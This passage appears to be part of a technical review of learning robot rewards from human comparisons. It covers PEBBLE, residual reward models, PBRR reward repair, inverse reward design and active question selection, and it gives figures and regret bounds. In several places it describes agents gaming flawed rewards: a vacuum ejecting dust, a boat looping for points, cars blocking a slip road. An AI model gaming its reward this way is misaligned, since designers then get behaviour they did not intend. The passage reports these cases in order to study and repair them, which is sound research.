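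With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward on the walking and running tasks, while the older method fell short with up to 2,100. PEBBLE also matched them on all six Meta-World tasks, but it needed far more answers. Opening a drawer took 25,000 or more, which would keep one person busy for over half a working week.

The drop from 900 to 50 comparisons for a backflip did not come from a controlled experiment. In both cases the researchers trained the robot themselves and judged the result by eye, knowing how the algorithm worked and what they wanted from it. In a more practical demonstration, Lee and colleagues found that a two-legged robot trained on its hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons and no hand-written reward, they got it to walk on both.

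A typical schedule for Meta-World in the B-Pref benchmark is 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Over 500,000 steps, that makes 5,000 comparisons and, if each episode lasts 500 steps, 1,000 episodes. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, a person would spend four to seven hours teaching the agent one skill.

On this schedule, the judge also sees a large share of what the agent does. Each comparison in the Meta-World tests shows two 25-step clips, so 50 comparisons cover 2,500 of every 5,000 steps, or half, if no clips overlap. The share was under 1% for Christiano and colleagues, mainly because their agents practised for much longer. A low percentage can therefore mean that the agent learns slowly, as well as that people have little to judge.

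### When some answers are wrong

Scripted teachers usually answer perfectly, so the budgets in the table are probably too low for human judges on the same tasks. B-Pref supports this, since performance in its tests often dropped when the teacher gave wrong answers. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the "mistake" teacher's 10% error rate cuts the information in each answer nearly in half, and B-Pref kept the number of questions fixed.

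The usual training loss magnifies the effect of wrong answers. Suppose the reward model correctly gives one clip a 95% chance of being chosen. A flipped answer then produces a gradient on the difference between the clips' total rewards that is 19 times as large as the gradient from a correct answer. If 10% of answers are wrong however obvious the choice, the model fits them best by giving the better clip a 90% chance in every pair, whether it is slightly better or far better. The model then fails to learn how much better one clip is than another, which is information the agent needs to make trade-offs.

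Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in their formula. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on a walking task, training the reward model towards 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, but it barely helped. Letting the teacher call a tie or skip a pair was more promising. On the four-legged walking task, teachers with these options were more useful than the oracle. When two clips are almost equal, the oracle still picks one, and the reward model is trained on that choice as if it were a definite preference.

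### What theory guarantees

Theorists usually measure an algorithm by its total shortfall while learning. They call this regret as well, but it covers the whole of training instead of a single clip. In the setting of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, the agent chooses two policies in each round, runs each of them once, and learns which run a person prefers. The regret for the round is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that after T rounds the total regret is at most about

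(√d + H² + |S|) √(dT) + √(|S| |A| T H)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features that describe a run, H is the number of steps in a run, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

The total shortfall over T rounds grows with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks with 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. Each round uses two episodes and one judgement, so it also takes four times as many of each. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the designers know the features, that a run's score is a weighted sum of those features, and that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. A robot with a camera has too many possible states for the bound to be useful in practice.

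Many algorithms with such guarantees are also slow to run, because they plan for the most favourable reward and environment that fit the data so far. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this step with randomised exploration, which is easier to compute, and still proves regret bounds. The method also selects informative comparisons in batches, so several people can answer at once. In experiments, it was competitive with learning from a known reward and needed few comparisons.

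Wang and colleagues ask whether learning from preferences is harder than learning from rewards, and mostly conclude that it isn't. Their method puts an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The program records one run by a random policy as a reference, and keeps a set of all the rewards that fit the answers so far.
2. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the program checks whether the rewards in the set roughly agree on how much better the run is than the reference.
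3. If they agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the run with the reference many times and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the share of votes into a reward. It then removes the rewards that don't fit.

The agent needs no more episodes than it would with a known reward. The number of human judgements depends on how complicated the reward is, but not on how long the agent practises. With a finite number of states and actions, and an expected return within ε of the best, the agent needs about H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and

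H² |S|² |A|² / (α² ε²)

judgements, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The difficulty comes from α, the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible range of reward differences. If differences never exceed 3 points, 1/α² is about 490. If they can reach 10 points, it is about 485 million. When one run is far better than another, almost everyone picks it, so it is hard to tell from the votes whether it is better by 8 points or by 10.

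Step 4 also relies on people giving independent answers when they see the same pair repeatedly, but most people would repeat their first answer. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about a variant in which people rank several copies of the same two runs, and it also applies to their main method. The program could ask many different people instead, but the percentage would then partly measure how much they disagree.

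The guarantee requires noise in the answers. Suppose people always prefer a quick pass to a detour, and a detour to a collision. The robot can take the detour, or take a gamble that is equally likely to end in a quick pass or a collision. If a quick pass is worth 10 and a collision 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so the detour is the better choice if it is worth 6 but not if it is worth 4. Perfectly consistent people would give the same answers in both cases, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify from such answers.

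Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address the problem of large reward differences for language models, where people compare two responses to the same prompt. In earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of samples grew exponentially with the range of the reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute part of this problem to comparing new responses with those of a weak, fixed reference model.

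Suppose two policies score 5 and 6 and the reference scores 0. The policies beat the reference 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 comparisons. If people compare the two policies directly, they choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. Chen and colleagues therefore periodically replace the reference with the best policy so far. They prove that the number of samples then grows only polynomially with the range of the reward, and their method needed fewer samples than competing methods in tests on language models.

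Most of these guarantees assume that every answer reflects the same underlying reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead allows several sources to deviate from the true preferences, up to a fixed total over training. It proves an upper bound on regret that grows with this total, and a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid that growth.

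## Starting from a hand-written reward and learning the correction

When people teach a reward from scratch, many of their answers convey things the designers could have written down, such as that the robot should go to the door. Designers can reduce the number of answers needed by keeping their own formula and using human answers only to correct it.

Even a small mistake in the formula can ruin the agent's behaviour, because training steers the agent towards whatever earns the most reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites two well-known cases. A vacuum cleaner ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game loops in place to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many such cases to designers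 who misjudge how small rewards add up or fail to foresee which actions will earn the most. The paper calls the hand-written formula a proxy reward because it stands in for the ground-truth reward, which would fully express what people want but which nobody can observe.

### Fitting the sum

The reward model has two parts, a prior reward that stays fixed and a correction that a neural network learns:

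r = r_prior + correction

Training fits the sum to people's comparisons. If C(A) is the total correction over segment A, the model's prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = σ([R_prior(A) + C(A)] − [R_prior(B) + C(B)])

In the corridor, the task reward is 10 for the close pass and 6 for the passage. Suppose 73% of people choose the passage, which means its total reward should be 1 point higher than that of the close pass. Under the task reward alone, only 2% would choose it. To match people's choices, the correction has to lower the close pass by 5 points relative to the passage, which is the penalty for passing close. This penalty is already in task points, so the designers don't have to choose λ. They also don't count the task twice, because the correction contains only what the task reward lacks.

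The correction is easier to learn than the whole reward if the prior is right almost everywhere. As calculated earlier, a table of rewards for the corridor has 132 entries with ten possible levels each, and learning it takes at least 439 perfect answers. If the designers fill in the table and get exactly one entry wrong, there are 132 × 9 = 1,188 possible corrections, and 11 perfect answers could identify the right one. The prior also sends the robot towards the door from the start, so people have clips worth judging.

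The advantage shrinks when the prior's mistakes are complicated. For example, GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker gives half the maximum for standing still. Its speed score is 1 at the target of 1 metre per second, 0.14 at half that speed and 0.0003 at rest. A robot that barely moves therefore gains almost nothing by speeding up a little, so early in training it learns mainly to stand. Cao and colleagues say this is why learning was slower than with a simple penalty for not being upright.

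### A belief centred on the prior

Cao and colleagues derive their method, Residual Reward Models, from Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

p(reward | answers) ∝ p(answers | reward) × p(reward)

Before anyone answers a question, they assume that the true reward lies near the prior, with errors that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, of variance v. The logarithm of p(reward) is then −(r − r_prior)²/(2v) plus a constant, and r − r_prior is the correction. The most probable reward is therefore the one that minimises

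comparison loss + correction² / (2v)

A small v means high confidence in the prior. Suppose v is 1 and only the move beside the person needs correcting. If seven out of ten people choose the passage, the best estimate of the penalty is 3.4 points, which isn't enough to change the robot's route because the detour loses 4 points. If 73 out of 100 choose it, the estimate rises to 4.8 and the robot takes the passage. With v at 10, the first ten answers would have given an estimate of 4.6, which is enough to change the route.

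In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with a tanh function, which keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at each step. This is a bigger change than they suggest, because the squared penalty discourages every correction but allows a large one if enough answers support it, whereas tanh never allows a correction beyond ±1.

With this limit, the robot's reward model can't take 5 points off a single move. It could take 1 point off that move and 1 off each of four others nearby, but it would then penalise moves that nobody minds. The designers could avoid this by dividing the task reward by 5. The detour would then reduce the task reward by only 0.8, so a correction of −1 beside the person would change the route.

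The scale of the prior therefore matters a great deal, and Cao and colleagues give two different formulas for setting it. The main-text formula would multiply a prior with a spread of 0.05 by 20, while the appendix formula would leave it unchanged. They report that the appendix formula made no difference to any of the experiments, because the priors were already on a similar scale to the correction or smaller. If so, the limit of 1 probably restricted the correction very little, and the experiments don't show what happens when the limit is too tight.

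### Residual reward models in simulation

Cao and colleagues took priors from three sources:

- **Hand-written formulas.** For the robot arm, the formula penalised the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal.
- **A language model.** The team gave GPT-5 a description of the task and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. They took five replies, kept the one that executed best, and didn't revise it.
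- **Demonstrations.** The team used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The examples came from an agent already trained on the true reward, which designers facing a new task wouldn't have.

The team tested these priors on eight tasks, with ten training runs for each. Four tasks used a Meta-World robot arm, two involved walking, and two were versions of the arm tasks in which the agent learned from camera images. A scripted teacher supplied between 500 and 10,000 answers, depending on the task.

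On the arm tasks, agents learned faster with any of the three priors than with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from scratch. GPT-5's priors did best there, but on the walking tasks agents learned more slowly with them than with the hand-written penalty. Agents needed both the prior and the correction. On two arm tasks, agents trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised that to 100%. In the camera tasks, agents trained only on a hand-written or GPT-5 prior almost never succeeded, because those priors couldn't use the object's current position. With the correction, agents solved both tasks.

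The prior also reduced the number of answers needed. With batches of 5 answers instead of the usual 50, and so a total of 500 instead of 5,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with a hand-written or GPT-5 prior stayed at 85% or higher.

Cao and colleagues used *Button-press*, in which the arm has to push a button, to test the effect of wrong answers. The table gives the final success rates.

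| Prior | Bradley-Terry answers | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The method with no prior is PEBBLE in the first column of results and MRN, another method for learning from comparisons, in the other two, so the low figures of 16.0% and 2.3% are MRN's. Within each column, the prior helps a great deal, probably because wrong answers can't alter it and it keeps guiding the arm towards the button. Even with the hand-written prior, raising the error rate from 10% to 15% cut the success rate by more than half.

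The team also tried reversing the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. An agent trained only on this reward learned nothing useful, but with the correction it reached 100% success. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with good behaviour. Its output also has to be large enough to outweigh the prior. An output limited to 1 could outweigh a reversed prior that varies by a fraction of a point, but not one that varies by 10. On a second task, unlocking a door, the agent with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, so a bad prior can be worse than having none.

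### People and a physical robot

All these results depend on a scripted teacher. In a smaller test, five volunteers gave 400 answers while a simulated arm learned to open a window. The agent with a hand-written prior learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the screen showed each clip's total under the true reward as a guide for close calls, and the team asked the volunteers to avoid ties. Cao and colleagues report that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, so they weren't simply copying the totals, but the totals may still have influenced them. The team measured how often the window opened but not whether the volunteers liked how the arm moved.

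The team also ran trained policies on a physical Franka Panda arm without further training. The policies had learned in simulation from a scripted teacher, so this tests transfer to a real robot but not learning from people. In the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the agent with a prior succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 simulated steps, while PEBBLE never succeeded. In pushing the cube, the agent with a prior succeeded 95% of the time and PEBBLE 90%. Cao and colleagues state that each figure averages 100 trials, but some of the reported success rates, such as 33.3% and 93.3%, aren't possible with 100 trials, while all of them would be possible with 60.

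### Fine-tuning or adding

Freezing an existing reward model and learning a correction to it can work better than continuing to train the same network on human comparisons. Cao and colleagues tried both on *Button-press*, starting from a reward learned from demonstrations. The agent's success rate levelled off at 20% with continued training and reached 100% with the correction.

They attribute the failure of fine-tuning to switching losses. The network first learned by minimising squared error on demonstrations, then switched to the comparison loss after 400,000 steps. At the switch, the gradient fell almost to zero and the network stopped changing. This explains why the agent stopped improving, but not why the gradient vanished. A different learning rate or output layer might have prevented it. The test is a strong warning about this way of fine-tuning on this task, but it doesn't show that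 fine-tuning is worse in general.

### When the prior rewards the wrong behaviour

Most of Cao and colleagues' priors at least guided the agent towards the right behaviour, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked with proxy rewards that produce very bad behaviour. In one task, the agent controls self-driving cars joining a motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. It learns to block the slip road with its cars, which keeps motorway traffic moving quickly because nobody can join it.

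Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) also adds a learned correction, g, to the proxy. It differs from Residual Reward Models in how it selects the runs that people compare and how it fits the correction.

PBRR needs a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving that is safe but not necessarily good. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect k runs from the agent and k from the reference policy.
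3. Ask for a comparison of every agent run with every reference run, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Refit the correction to all the answers so far.

If the agent has learned to exploit a mistake in the reward, the reference runs show people something better to prefer. The correction then minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = comparison loss for (proxy + g)
+ w₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs that the proxy ranked correctly
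+ w₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly

g(A) is the total correction over run A. The w₁ term penalizes changes where the proxy already matches human preferences. The w₂ term penalizes raising the reward of the preferred run, so lowering the other run's reward fixes a wrong ranking with the smallest penalty. Both weights start at 10 and shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the comparison loss dominates once there are enough of these pairs.

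The delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and an oversized bonus of 2 points per forward step. Without discounting, 200 moves of pacing earn 200 points and a direct delivery earns 30, but people prefer the delivery. The model could match this preference by adding more than 170 points to the delivery or by subtracting more than 170 from the pacing. The w₂ term makes it subtract from the pacing.

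This choice assumes that the proxy is too optimistic, meaning that it never gives a move less reward than the ground truth does. It also helps the agent explore, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show in a gridworld where the agent should water tomatoes by visiting their squares. The proxy also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The reference policy visits only three of the tomatoes. With the ordinary comparison loss, people's preference for the reference runs raised the reward on the squares in those runs, so the agent copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes. With the three-term loss, the sprinkler lost its value while the unvisited tomatoes kept theirs, so the agent went on to try them.

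### Results on reward-hacking benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four benchmarks. A program sampled all the answers from the Bradley-Terry model, using the ground-truth reward.

| Benchmark | Flaw in the proxy reward | Comparisons per round | PBRR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | 361 | Ahead of every rival |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 | Level with learning from scratch |
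| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | 1,521 | Ahead of every rival |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 | Ahead of every rival |

PBRR outperformed the reference policy on all four benchmarks. The main results use three runs per method. After six more runs, PBRR significantly outperformed every competing method in at least one round on every benchmark except traffic, and no competing method significantly outperformed PBRR in any round after the methods began using people's answers.

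The insulin result is encouraging because the proxy reward in that benchmark isn't always too optimistic. It penalises expensive treatment that would benefit the patient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried pessimistic proxies on the other three benchmarks, and PBRR still did well. But when they trained a new agent on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than during the repair, the patient's results got worse.

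The method of Cao and colleagues, one of the baselines, did poorly on the tomato benchmark even with many comparisons. Its agent headed for the sprinkler, passing a few tomatoes on the way. All the comparisons were between runs like this, and the simulated judge preferred those that visited more of the tomatoes along the route. The correction therefore raised the reward on the squares with those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Switching this baseline to the three-term loss closed the gap with PBRR only on the traffic benchmark. PBRR also did worse with the ordinary loss, so both the reference policy and the loss matter.

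The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cao and colleagues. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the learning algorithm and used whole runs instead of short clips, except in the insulin benchmark, where they used thirds of runs. They kept the tanh limit on Cao and colleagues' correction but describe no such limit on their own. If the proxy reward is too high by more than 1 point per step, the limited correction can't remove the excess, which could explain part of the gap. The results are still good evidence that a correction can fail when the prior keeps the agent away from behaviour people would prefer.

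The experiments also use far more comparisons than people could provide. Two rounds on the pandemic benchmark take 12,482 comparisons, each between two sequences of 192 lockdown decisions. But the 6,241 comparisons in each round involve only 158 different runs. A person who could rank those runs consistently would need about 1,000 comparisons, and the other answers would follow from the ranking.

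Learning from scratch produced a different kind of reward hacking. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato benchmark, the learned function rewarded the agent each time it entered a tomato square, whether or not the tomato was already watered, so the agent stayed at one tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't find this mistake in the rewards that PBRR repaired. But PBRR did badly when they replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

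### What the theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a more cautious version of PBRR. It keeps track of every policy that could still be best and estimates how much it would learn from comparing each pair. It compares the agent with the reference policy if that would reveal at least a set fraction, 1/C₁, of what the most informative pair would. Otherwise it compares the most informative pair.

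Its total regret is at most about C₁ times the bound for learning from scratch, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take from Pacchiano and colleagues. The proof needs the same assumptions. The theorem shows that starting from a proxy is not much worse than starting from nothing, but because C₁ is at least 1, it doesn't prove that the proxy saves any comparisons.

Tracking every policy that might be best is impractical in the benchmarks, so the tested version always compares the agent with the reference policy. The regret bound doesn't cover this version, but another theorem does under strong assumptions: people always prefer the run with less regret, they compare every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and the repaired reward fits every answer. If the agent's policy then stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The agent's runs are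 optimal under the repaired reward, so they score at least as high as any reference run. Because that reward fits people's answers, people must also rank the agent's runs at least as high.

Doing at least as well as the reference policy guarantees very little if that policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a randomly initialised reference policy and found that PBRR performed about as well as before. That makes sense when the proxy leads to behaviour so bad that people can prefer even random behaviour to it, but a random reference wouldn't help the person in the corridor. If the reference robot wanders and never arrives, people will probably prefer a delivery with a close pass to no delivery. The task reward already ranks those two runs correctly, so the w₁ term discourages any change and the close pass stays unpenalised. The designers would need a reference robot that takes the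 passage.

### Marking what went wrong

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a method in which people point out mistakes instead of comparing runs. After each stage of training, a person watches the runs that score highest under the current reward, marks the start and end of any bad stretch, and can give a reason. The reason might be a feature such as speed, an action such as changing lanes, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". The program then makes many training examples from each marked stretch by keeping whatever the person named as important and randomising the rest.

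A neural network then learns to predict how often people have marked a stretch of behaviour. The agent's reward for the next stage is the written reward minus a penalty, which is λ times that prediction. The designers again have to choose λ, but repeated marking can partly make up for a bad choice. Suppose λ is 1, the penalty applies once per delivery, and somebody marks the close pass at every stage. The penalty grows by 1 point each time, so the robot switches to the passage after the fifth marking, when the penalty exceeds the 4 points it loses by taking that detour. The penalty is then just large enough to change the route and needn't reflect how much the person minds the close pass.

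Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three incomplete rewards. In a small grid, the agent lost 1 point for each step forward and gained 1 at the goal, but turning had no penalty, so it turned on the spot forever. The other two rewards left out lane changes on a motorway and delivery costs in a warehouse. They report that ITERS corrected the behaviour in all three, but the feedback came from simulated users, with rules that matched the missing part of the reward.

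### Errors that nobody is shown

People can only correct behaviour they see, so PBRR can settle on a mediocre policy if the agent never tries a better one. This can happen in the four ways described below.

| Route | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 0 |
| East | 10 | 6 |
| South | 9 | 9 |
| Reference | 4 | 4 |

The agent first takes the north route. People prefer the reference route, so the correction lowers the north route below 4. The agent then takes the east route, which people prefer to the reference. The proxy already ranks these two routes the same way, so the correction doesn't change, and the agent never tries the best route, the south one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure. Comparing the agent's routes with one another wouldn't help unless the agent sometimes took the south route. The more cautious version of PBRR, which looks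 for informative pairs, could make that comparison.

Some errors in a hand-written reward can't appear during training because the situations that reveal them haven't arisen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and preferring dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she never thinks of it, and the reward doesn't penalise driving through it.

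Their answer, inverse reward design, asks no further questions. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places where she tested it. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in their test environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the written reward in the test environment)

where β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Suppose they tested the delivery robot only in an empty corridor. A true reward with no penalty for passing close to people and one with a 5-point penalty would both give the same result there, so the written reward is equally good evidence for each. When a person appears, the robot should treat both as possible.

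The robot's choice now depends on how it handles uncertainty. If both rewards are equally likely, the average penalty is 2.5 points, so the close pass is worth 7.5 on average and the passage 6, and a robot that maximises the average still passes close. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward values the close pass at 5 and takes the passage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of cautious planning, and in their simulations the robot did much better than one that took the written reward literally. But such caution would also make the robot avoid harmless things that the designers never tested, such as a new carpet.

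Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward works well in the test environment. The speed reward for motorway traffic fails there too, so this assumption would be false. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes good test results easier to achieve by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment. It then combines these rewards into one estimate of the true reward, assuming each was written independently.

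*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) returns to using human answers by having the designer choose between candidate rewards. Gajcin and colleagues object that the designer must then know every part of the reward in advance and understand how each affects behaviour. For example, a designer who had never thought of lava would have no reason to include it among the choices.

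## Learning more from each human answer

Designers can reduce the number of questions people have to answer even when there is no hand-written reward to correct. The reward model can reuse what it learned on earlier tasks, the program can choose its questions more carefully, and people can give answers that each provide more than one bit of information. Each method requires an additional assumption about the tasks or the people.

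### Reusing earlier tasks

Many tasks have parts in common. A robot arm must move its hand to the object before it can close a window or open a drawer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train a reward model on earlier tasks so that people only have to teach it what is different about a new one.

They took ten Meta-World tasks with 25 variations each, and used the known rewards to generate 6,000 comparisons for every variation. They then looked for starting weights ψ that a few new answers could easily adjust:

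ψ = argmin Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, L is the usual comparison loss, and α is the training step size. The term ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the network's weights after one training step on that task. The method therefore needs weights that are one small step away from fitting each task. No single set of weights could fit every task at once if one task rewards opening a door and another rewards closing it.

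Each time people answer questions about a new task, the program resets the network to ψ and adapts it to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previous weights gave worse results.

Agents using the pretrained model reached nearly 100% success on almost all of six new tasks, with a scripted teacher giving a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE had used at most. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. On tasks where PEBBLE had needed 50,000 comparisons, the pretrained model used 2,500, which would take a person about two hours.

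However, pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, which would take people 1,250 hours to label. The method saves effort only if designers already have rewards for the earlier tasks or can get labels some other way. Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating labels by assuming that an agent trained on a task does it better than agents trained on other tasks.

The method also assumes that the new task resembles the old ones and has the same states and actions. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better on a very different task. They didn't test this, but one of their trials with a human judge offers weak evidence for it. PEBBLE couldn't learn to close a window from the judge's answers, but it made some progress on closing a door, which the arm can do by slamming into it. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh cite as a case where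 pretraining constrained the model too much.

That judge was an expert who knew the method. In another test, four people each gave 48 answers per agent to teach a simulated arm to reach a target, and all four got better results with pretraining. Performance began to drop when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. With the pretrained method, a physical arm stopped an average of about 6 cm from two reaching targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm with PEBBLE. Neither method's averages were within the 2.5 cm that counted as success.

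All these tests concerned what the robot should achieve, such as a position or a speed, not how it should behave around people. A delivery robot pretrained in ten empty buildings might quickly learn to find the door in an eleventh, but people would still have to teach it to treat a person differently from a box.

### Fading out a rough task reward

In human-robot interaction, designers often know roughly what the task is but not how a particular person wants it done. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, use a rough task reward to get the robot started and then remove it. This is a partial exception to learning without a hand-written reward. They put the weight, here called w, on the task reward instead of the human term:

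R_total = w · R_task + R_human, where w = w₀(T − t)/T

T is the length of training and t is the current step. At first, the robot learns the basic movement from the rough reward. As w falls to zero by the end of training, the learned reward increasingly determines how the robot performs that movement. Knox and Stone instead faded out the human term and kept the task reward.

Liu and Chen tested this on a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The rough reward was the negative distance from spoon to mouth. A scripted teacher compared whole feeding attempts using a fuller reward, which also penalised spilling food, moving fast and pressing hard on the person. The robot did almost as well as one trained on the fuller reward, and better than robots trained by PEBBLE or a similar method without the rough reward. Robots trained on the rough reward alone did poorly. The robot also did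 well with the flawed teachers from B-Pref.

The rough reward improved exploration but didn't reduce what people have to teach. Because w ends at zero, the learned reward has to cover the whole task as well as the person's wishes, which a learned correction would not. Every preference-based method in the comparison used 50,000 answers, so the test shows better results from the same number of answers, but not whether fewer would be enough. The test used three training runs, and because it used only one fixed set of wishes, it didn't test whether the robot could adapt to different people.

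The schedule for shrinking w also needs care. Liu and Chen also tried reducing w by a fixed fraction at every step. At a rate of one part in 100,000, less than 1% of w is left after 500,000 steps, in a run lasting 8 million or more. They recommend keeping the rough reward active for longer, and they still had to tune w₀.

### Choosing the question

A human's choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and many choices provide far less. In active selection, the program estimates how much information each possible pair would provide and shows the person the pair with the highest estimate.

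Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to the person minding a close pass, with a penalty of 5 points, and not minding at all. As before, the task reward is 10 for a 10-move delivery and 6 for a 14-move one.

| Pair of clips | Chance of picking the first if the person minds | Chance if they don't | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage route or close pass | 73% | 2% | 0.47 bits |
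| 10 moves or 14 moves, nobody nearby | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Left lane or right lane, nobody nearby, equally quick | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last column is

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

where H is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. For the passage and the close pass, the program's uncertainty about the answer is 0.95 bits. If it knew whether the person minded, 0.48 bits would remain on average, and the difference is 0.47. If the person picks the passage, the robot's belief that they mind rises from 50% to 98%. If they pick the close pass, it falls to 21%.

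The program shouldn't simply ask the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict. In the example of the two lanes, it can't predict which lane somebody will pick, but it would learn nothing about close passes from the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, lists three common rules for selecting a question: the most uncertain answer, the most uncertain difference in reward, and the highest expected information gain. Here the first rule selects the choice between lanes, while the other two select the passage and the close pass.

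A neural reward model has too many possible settings to list like this, so researchers often train several networks and ask people about the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagree most. Results have been uneven. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, this helped noticeably with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks.

Part of the trouble is that people can't always see the difference between the two options in a pair. Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs on which their networks' predictions disagreed often looked identical to a human judge, because only the positions of the robot's joints differed slightly. They let judges skip such pairs and added more randomly chosen ones. If people couldn't see how close the delivery robot came and guessed half the time, the expected information from that pair would fall from 0.47 bits to 0.10, so a program that doesn't account for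 guessing will overestimate how much it can learn from subtle comparisons.

### How much selection saves

In one simulation, choosing which questions to ask, rather than asking at random, cut the number needed by about half. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a model needed 958 answers to random questions before it got only 10% of preferences wrong. It needed 563 when questions were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a rule that concentrates on unresolved boundaries between preferred and rejected outcomes. Noisy answers raised all three numbers but increased the relative advantage of choosing questions.

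Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replace the group of networks with a single network and an estimate of its uncertainty. They compute how sharply the training loss rises when the weights in the network's last layer change. If changing a weight hardly affects the loss, the answers so far say little about that weight, so predictions that depend on it are uncertain. The program takes the most promising candidate under one plausible setting of the weights. It then pairs that candidate with a strong rival, with one whose chance of winning is very uncertain, or with a compromise between the two. (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead tracks uncertainty along a few directions in which all the network's weights moved during early training.)

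Cercola and colleagues tested this on a small language model, with another reward model answering in place of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained with the best of five settings predicted 59.7% of unseen choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for random selection, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the best setting gave 63.5% and random selection gave 54.9%. All five settings beat random selection in both tests, but guessing would give 50%, so both models were weak. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether the language model's responses improved.

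Other evidence from language models is less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a similar two-stage selection rule with random choice on equal budgets and finds random choice hard to beat. It suggests that a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a carefully chosen one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that spends most of its time in empty corridors, because few of its clips show anything worth asking about.

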